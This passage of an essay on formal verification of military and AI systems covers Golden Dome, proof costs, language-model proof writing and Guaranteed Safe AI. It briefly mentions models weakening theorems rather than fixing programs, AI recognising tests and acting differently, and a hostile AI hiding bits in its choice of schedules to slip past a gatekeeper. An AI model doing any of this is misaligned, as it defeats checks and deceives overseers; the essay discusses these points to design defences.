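The government's concern about suppliers was central to its dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance, while Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, arguing that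 its ability to influence its models endangered security. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that an appeals court accepted this argument in September, although another federal court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation.

### Rules outside the United States

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The United States, Britain, China and Russia were among the countries that had consistently resisted a binding treaty, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. In 2023 the convention's members told a group of experts to work out, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement and to report to a conference in 2026. The Congressional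 Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The American directive does have definitions that an engineer can apply to a design.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement may matter politically, but it is a very weak specification, since a human was also involved when Patriot shot down the Tornado.

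Britain once required proof. Interim Defence Standard 00-55, issued in 1991, made formal methods mandatory for safety-critical software in military equipment. The project on which King and his colleagues used SPARK had to meet this standard, so compulsory proof is practical for military software at that scale. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence replaced 00-55 with a standard that let developers choose their methods, provided they could make a convincing case that the system was safe.

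### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered a defence of the United States against missile attack, now called Golden Dome. The plan is to combine radars, other sensors and several layers of interceptors, some of them in space. The Axios report *The ups and downs of Trump's Golden Dome gambit* (2026) gave the summer of 2028 as the date for the system to be operating in some form. That may be optimistic. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technologies quickly and within budget.

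Congress approved $23 billion for the programme in 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Budget Data Still Lacking, Impeding Oversight, Appropriators Say*, and the administration has requested $17.5 billion for fiscal 2027. Estimates of the total differ enormously:

| Estimate | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| White House | $175 billion | 3 years |
| Congressional Budget Office | $1.2 trillion | 20 years |

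The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives the second estimate, for a system that could do what Trump's order described. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, objected in Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026) that the office had used outdated costs. Both sides may have a point, because they are pricing different systems.

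The most expensive undecided question is whether to put interceptors in orbit. Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that the programme would not produce them if they proved unaffordable. Intercepting missiles from orbit has become harder since the 1980s, because a modern solid-fuel missile burns for only about three minutes. An interceptor travelling at 8 kilometres a second needs just over two minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres, which leaves about 55 seconds to detect the launch, decide and fire. A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres covers 0.6 per cent of the Earth's surface, so if the interceptors were spread evenly, only about six in every 1,000 could reach a given missile in time.

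With so little time, the degree of automation is crucial. Under Directive 3000.09, Golden Dome would be semi-autonomous if a commander selected a group of missiles already in flight, but autonomous if a commander activated the satellites in advance and they attacked whatever rose from a certain region. An autonomous system might need the senior review, since an interceptor orbiting over another country is hard to describe as local defence of an American base. But the directive allows for defensive weapons located away from the base they protect, so the Pentagon might argue otherwise.

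Outsiders cannot tell which arrangement the programme has chosen. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office had to work from Trump's order because the administration had given no details of what the system would look like. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget* reports that congressional appropriators had already complained that they lacked the budget information they needed for oversight. GovCon Wire's *Golden Dome Update* mentions plans to integrate AI, which makes the need for evidence more pressing. Without a published design or specification, nobody outside the programme can judge whether its command software could be proved correct or whether anyone has tried. Parnas also complained about the missing specification in 1985.

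### Parnas's six characteristics today

Parnas gave six characteristics of the SDI software that he thought would make it untrustworthy. Whether they apply to Golden Dome depends largely on the size of the attack:

| Characteristic in 1985 | A few missiles from a small power | A large attack by Russia or China |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows in advance how targets and decoys will behave | Partly true | True |
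| Nobody knows which sensors, weapons and links will be working | Less of a problem | True |
| Realistic tests are impossible | No longer true of the interceptors | True |
| Nobody can repair the software during the battle | True | True |
| Deadlines are strict and the workload is unpredictable | Workload now manageable | True |
| Many parts change independently | True | True |

Testing has changed the most. The United States has interceptors in Alaska and California for use against a small number of long-range missiles, and by the end of 2023 they had hit their targets in 12 of 21 tests. If every test had the same chance of success, that chance is probably between 34 and 78 per cent. Four interceptors that each had the 57 per cent success rate seen in the tests would destroy a warhead about 97 per cent of the time if they failed independently. But only one test, in 2019, used two interceptors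 against the same target, and no test resembled a large attack.

Defences against shorter-range missiles have also seen heavy combat. In 2024 Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel in one night in April and about 180 in October, and American destroyers helped defend against both attacks. This is far better evidence than SDI could have had, and engineers had almost six months between the attacks to correct any faults they had found. But the missiles carried no nuclear weapons, and Iran did not destroy the defenders' satellites. A nuclear attack on the United States would probably be over in less than an hour, so the fourth characteristic still holds. According to Bloomberg's account of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, even the $1.2 trillion system would probably fail to stop an all-out attack.

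The enemy still controls the first characteristic. The Pentagon has learned a great deal about other countries' weapons from decades of watching their missile tests, but a government can hold back its best decoys until a war.

On the second characteristic, Parnas wrote that he had seen software survive the loss of components only when engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. A small power may be unable to damage Golden Dome's satellites. Ordinary equipment failures would then be the main concern, and the first three conditions could hold. Russia and China have both destroyed satellites of their own in tests. If either attacked Golden Dome's satellites before launching its missiles, the losses would be neither rare nor independent.

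The fifth characteristic is less serious now because computers are many thousands of times faster than in 1985. Parnas argued that a program can meet its deadlines reliably only if its designers know the worst case and plan for it. Tools such as aiT can now help designers prove that a program will keep up with a given number of objects, and faster computers let them set that number higher, but an enemy may still launch more.

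The sixth characteristic may now pose a greater problem. SDI's planners expected sensors and weapons to change over many years, whereas the Pentagon's Space Development Agency now plans to award contracts for a new batch of missile-tracking satellites every two years and to replace each batch about five years after launch. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) describes this schedule and urges the agency to be more realistic about delivery risks. If the schedule holds, two or three generations of satellites will usually be in orbit at once. A proof that they work together would have to cover every combination of generations, or engineers would have to extend it for each new batch.

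## The cost of proof and AI systems that write proofs

Extending a proof to each new batch of missile-tracking satellites would take skilled labour every two years, and the cost of that labour is the main reason proof has stayed rare. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, or one for every 435 lines of the kernel's C code, and has 23 lines for each line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, puts the total at about 25 person-years including design, documentation and programming, so the proof took roughly four times as much work as everything else. The verified compiler CompCert had eight lines of proof for each line of code, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), an article on the website of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover.

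Proof compared well on cost with other ways of making software very reliable. Gernot Heiser, a leader of the seL4 group, cited an estimate by the manufacturer Green Hills of about $1,000 per line for its own high-assurance kernel in *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). He put the cost of the verified seL4 kernel well below that, but still at two to three times the cost of ordinary software. A company whose customers accept ordinary software has little reason to pay the difference.

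Long statements are especially laborious to prove. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) discusses how to estimate the effort in advance, using evidence that the length of a proof grows roughly with the square of the length of the statement. A statement ten times as long then needs about a hundred times as much proof, whereas ten separate short statements need only ten times as much. This helps explain why the small steps of the B method saved so much work on line 14.

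Even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code, verifying 10 million lines of SDI software at seL4's rate would have required about 23,000 person-years and 230 million lines of proof.

### Repairing proofs

When a program changes, its proof usually has to change too. The seL4 team reported in 2009 that a new system call, which combined a few existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another change, a new kind of access right for replying to messages, affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year. The kernel created and deleted these rights as it ran, which broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

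The firing interlock in the first section shows why a small change can require so much work. The Cancel operation is a single line, but once it is added, *fired* no longer implies *authorised*. Someone has to find a new invariant and prove it for every operation, including those that have not changed.

### A writer and a checker

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do much of this work. They write proofs in a loop with a proof checker, which for the interlock might go as follows:

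1. A person supplies the program and the theorem, that *fired* always implies *authorised*.
2. The model proposes a proof that uses the theorem itself as the invariant.
3. The checker rejects the proof at Fire and returns the case it could not confirm, in which *armed* is true and *authorised* is false.
4. The model receives this error along with its failed attempt, and adds the statement that *armed* implies *authorised*.
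5. The checker confirms every step and accepts the proof.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. It does not matter if they invent nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. If the maintenance engineer had removed the condition from Arm, the checker would have rejected every proof the model tried, and the loop would have run until the money ran out. That outcome alone would not have shown that the program was wrong, since the model might have missed a valid proof.

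People therefore don't have to trust the model that writes the proof, but they do have to trust the checker, the theorem and any axioms. The Ethereum Foundation audited a published claim about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The auditors went through the files for Lean, a widely used proof checker, and listed what the developers had proved and assumed. The developers had announced several assumptions, including that the system's memory behaves consistently and that the mechanism joining separately proved parts works. Such an audit is much quicker than reading the proofs, and it would have caught the bad axioms that reviewers found in SIFT's proof in 1983.

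### Tests of AI-written proofs

Researchers measure progress with collections of programs to verify. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published the largest in 2025, with 12,504 specifications in three languages. They called the task "vericoding", because the model must write both a program and its proof. That year, Jianxing Qin and colleagues tested models on FSCQ, a file system that people had already verified.

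| Test | What the models had to write | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Existing Dafny programs, 2024 | Missing annotations, such as loop invariants | 68% |
| Existing Dafny programs, 2025 | Missing annotations | 96% |
| Vericoding in Dafny, 2025 | Program and proof | 82% |
| Vericoding in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, 2025 | Program and proof | 44% |
| Vericoding in Lean, 2025 | Program and proof | 27% |
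| FSCQ, 2025 | Proofs of the file system's theorems | 38% |

Dafny's scores are higher partly because its automatic prover fills in many steps, while in Lean the model must supply more of them. Most of the programs were also short. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert reported that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, completed many complex steps alone but still needed a human "project manager".

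These results are already out of date. In 2026 a researcher at zkSecurity had AI agents write programs directly in RISC-V instructions and prove them correct in Lean, which removes the need to trust a compiler. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that Claude had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, about 65 times the length of the seL4 proof. Those lines form the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem and include 29,500 intermediate theorems.

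### From random tests to theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied the technique to software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running small test programs on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any cause a crash.

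The project turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), there were 239 of them, each with roughly this form:

```
for every input x smaller than 64 MB,
   the test program, given x, exits normally, with no crash,
   no memory error and no failed assertion
```

An assertion is a check that programmers write into the code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a tiny share of them. Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and sometimes had to patch a library before it could prove the theorem.

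*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Tom Smith, 2026) describes proofs that total 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, and almost 80 per cent of the length that SDI's software would have needed at seL4's ratio of proof to code. The quantity of proof is therefore no longer the obstacle it was in the 1980s. But these are separate theorems about separate libraries, and each establishes much less than the seL4 proof does. A library for decoding images could return a blank image every time without crashing and still satisfy its theorem, much as Patriot's software at Dhahran kept running but failed to track the incoming missile.

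The weak property also made the project possible on this scale. Almost nobody wants a program to crash, so the team did not need a separate specification of what each library should do. The theorems depend on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux and cover only single-threaded test programs. They do not cover an application that calls a library differently or runs it on an Arm phone.

### Certificates for controllers

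Verifying a vehicle requires theorems about its motion, and for these too, one program can search for a proof while another checks it. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on the subject, recommends neural certificates for systems too complicated to verify by hand. In the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann describes such a certificate as a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. One common kind is a quantity that keeps falling until the vehicle is where it should be.

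Suppose an aircraft on a taxiway is p metres from the centre line and drifting sideways at s metres per second. Each second, its controller changes p to p/2 + s and s to s/2. A learning program first proposes the quantity p² + s². The checker finds a counterexample at p = 1 and s = 1, where the quantity rises from 2 to 2.5. The learning program uses the counterexample to propose p² + 2s², which falls from 3 to 2.75 at the same point. The checker can prove that the new quantity falls everywhere except at zero. An aircraft that starts at that point will therefore stay within about 1.7 metres of the line at every one-second step.

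Alessandro Abate and colleagues published a loop of this kind in 2021, in which the proposed quantity is a small neural network. The loop automates the search for an invariant, which is often the hardest part of a proof about a controller. People still have to supply accurate equations of motion.

### Specifications that ask for too little

In 1985, Parnas and Brian Cantwell Smith argued that the specification itself may be wrong. Making proofs easier to produce does not solve this problem and makes it more pressing, because people may come to rely on thousands of theorems that nobody has read.

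Suppose a missile defence sorts incoming warheads by the number of seconds until impact, and the input is 90, 40, 90. The right output is 40, 90, 90. The obvious specification says that the output must be in order, but this is far too weak:

| What the specification requires | A wrong output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The times are in order | An empty list |
| Also, the output is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
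| Also, the output contains the same values as the input and no others | 40, 40, 90 |
| Also, each value occurs as often as in the input | None |

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first specification, and proving this is trivial. The defence would then ignore every attack, even though the program had been proved correct. The error in the third row is easier to miss, because a reader may take "the same values" to include how many times each occurs. Even the last specification does not ensure that the program finishes in time to be useful.

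A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that every program satisfies it. For example, if its precondition is that the aircraft is above 40,000 feet and below 10,000 metres, no aircraft can meet that condition, because 10,000 metres is about 32,800 feet. A proof checker will still accept a proof that a program satisfies the specification.

The danger is greater when the same model writes the specification, the program and the proof. If the model misinterprets the task, all three can contain the same mistake and still be consistent with each other. A model that cannot prove a theorem may also weaken the theorem if that is easier than repairing the program. When Zhe Ye and colleagues tested models in 2025 on a benchmark called VERINA, the best one wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong in only about half the tasks. Newer models are better, but nobody can check a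 specification against people's intentions as mechanically as they can check a proof, because those intentions are not written in a formal language.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how two versions of Claude wrote the main definitions and theorem statements for a cryptographic protocol called VEIL, then generated the proofs largely on their own. The models worked from a paper containing a human-written proof. This reduced the risk of an error in the formal statements going unnoticed, because a reader could compare them with the paper. A new weapon controller would have no such paper unless its designers wrote one first.

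Engineers can forbid the model to change the theorem once people have approved it, and check that at least one realistic input satisfies the precondition. They can also replace the program with deliberately wrong ones, such as a sorter that returns an empty list. If the checker accepts a proof that one of these meets the specification, the specification is too weak. This method works well for mistakes people think of, but it would not have shown the designers of the Thule radar that they had overlooked the moon.

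### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what AI systems themselves do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out, particularly if a system can recognise a test and behave differently in it. The paper notes that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months beforehand. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Clark Barrett, who had helped develop Reluplex.

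Their proposal has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

McCarthy's control tower had the same structure in 1989, with a theory of pilots and radar as the world model and safe landings as the specification. The ambition to apply this structure to AI systems whose workings nobody understands is new, as is the hope that other AI systems will help write all three parts.

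Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it could provide. World models range from none, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited and models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a description of everything people might want in every situation, which nobody expects to write soon. The verifier's eleven levels range from no guarantee to a proof short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the top three levels strong enough, which excludes even very thorough automated testing.

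One way to use the components is to build a gatekeeper, a small program that checks an AI system's proposed actions before they take effect. An AI system that manages an electricity grid might propose a schedule for the next 15 minutes, with a proof that no line will overload as long as demand stays within a stated range. If the proof is valid, the gatekeeper allows the schedule to run. Otherwise, it leaves a conventional controller in charge. The Simplex architecture is similar but uses a fixed test instead of a proof.

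A hostile AI system could still hide a message in its choice among acceptable schedules. If 1,024 schedules meet the specification, choosing one can convey ten bits. Ammann, another of the 17 authors, therefore suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system could then only give the unique solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

The guarantee weakens over time because the world model may be wrong at any step. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a second and ε at one in a million, this bound is 99.6 per cent for an hour, about 92 per cent for a day and practically zero for a year, although the proof is still valid. The usual solution is to verify the system for a short period and switch it to a safe mode unless a new proof arrives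 in time. This works only if the system has a safe mode, and a missile defence system under attack does not.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols and cannot give strong guarantees about physical outcomes. Engineers used formal tools on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission, and the proofs did not cover the rest.

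Dickson's main example was a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it will never produce anything harmful. Dickson argued that knowing what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body. In 2022 the leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require measuring the body's initial state, and mapping one cubic millimetre of brain had produced 1.4 petabytes of data. More capable AI would help with the proofs, but Dickson saw little evidence that it would solve these problems of modelling and measurement.

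Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that a world model has to be sound but not exact. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself. For a virus, it might be enough to check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refuse the sequence if so. This rule would also forbid some useful gene therapies. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the original proposal, responded to similar criticism by suggesting an even simpler rule, that the machine make only sequences on an approved list.

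The reply is convincing where a simple limit is known to hold. The proofs about robots among pedestrians already work this way, since they assume only a maximum walking speed. The reply is less convincing for biology. A sequence can harm people without helping a virus enter a cell, for example by coding for a toxin, so a rule about cell entry does not exclude every harmful sequence. Omohundro's list avoids this problem only by relying on the people who compile it to judge what is safe.

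Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, made similar criticisms in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said the biological proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In answer to Ammann, he called it "risible" to claim that sound models could be precise enough to be useful. He also complained that advocates use well-understood, closed settings to argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary.

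He is right about the mismatch, and Ammann concedes part of it. She considers the approach unsuitable for problems that depend on what individual people do, and for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for natural language. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and the software of critical infrastructure. By that standard, missile defence is a poor candidate because so much depends on the choices of a few enemy commanders.

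Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if people believed the guarantee. This objection is weaker because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor checks whether the world still fits that model, as the ModelPlex monitors do for a braking car.

Dickson also pointed out that a buyer can check a proof about a machine but cannot easily tell whether their machine is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. Better modelling would not solve this problem, which Ammann's programme thesis lists among its open questions.

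### Safeguarded AI after its change of course

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas that the British government has funded. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, earlier ran HACMS at DARPA. David Dalrymple led it from its start in 2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind gatekeepers.

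ARIA abandoned part of that plan in its thesis of May 2026. AI had improved faster than it expected, so it moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools that any capable model can use. It also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the core mission, a mathematical toolkit for assurance, is unchanged under the new leadership.

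The tools are meant to let many AI agents work on proofs at once and to help people examine the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these specifications and assumptions as proofs become too long for anyone to read. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the world model can be a description of a processor or a network. This fits the critics' view that proof works best on software, although ARIA attributed the change to the pace of AI and the state of international politics.

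Control systems for energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. In the thesis, some of these would have a main controller, a monitor and a backup, with a proof covering their combined behaviour. ARIA accepts applications in quarterly rounds but expects to fund only a few projects this way, and the programme ends in December 2027.
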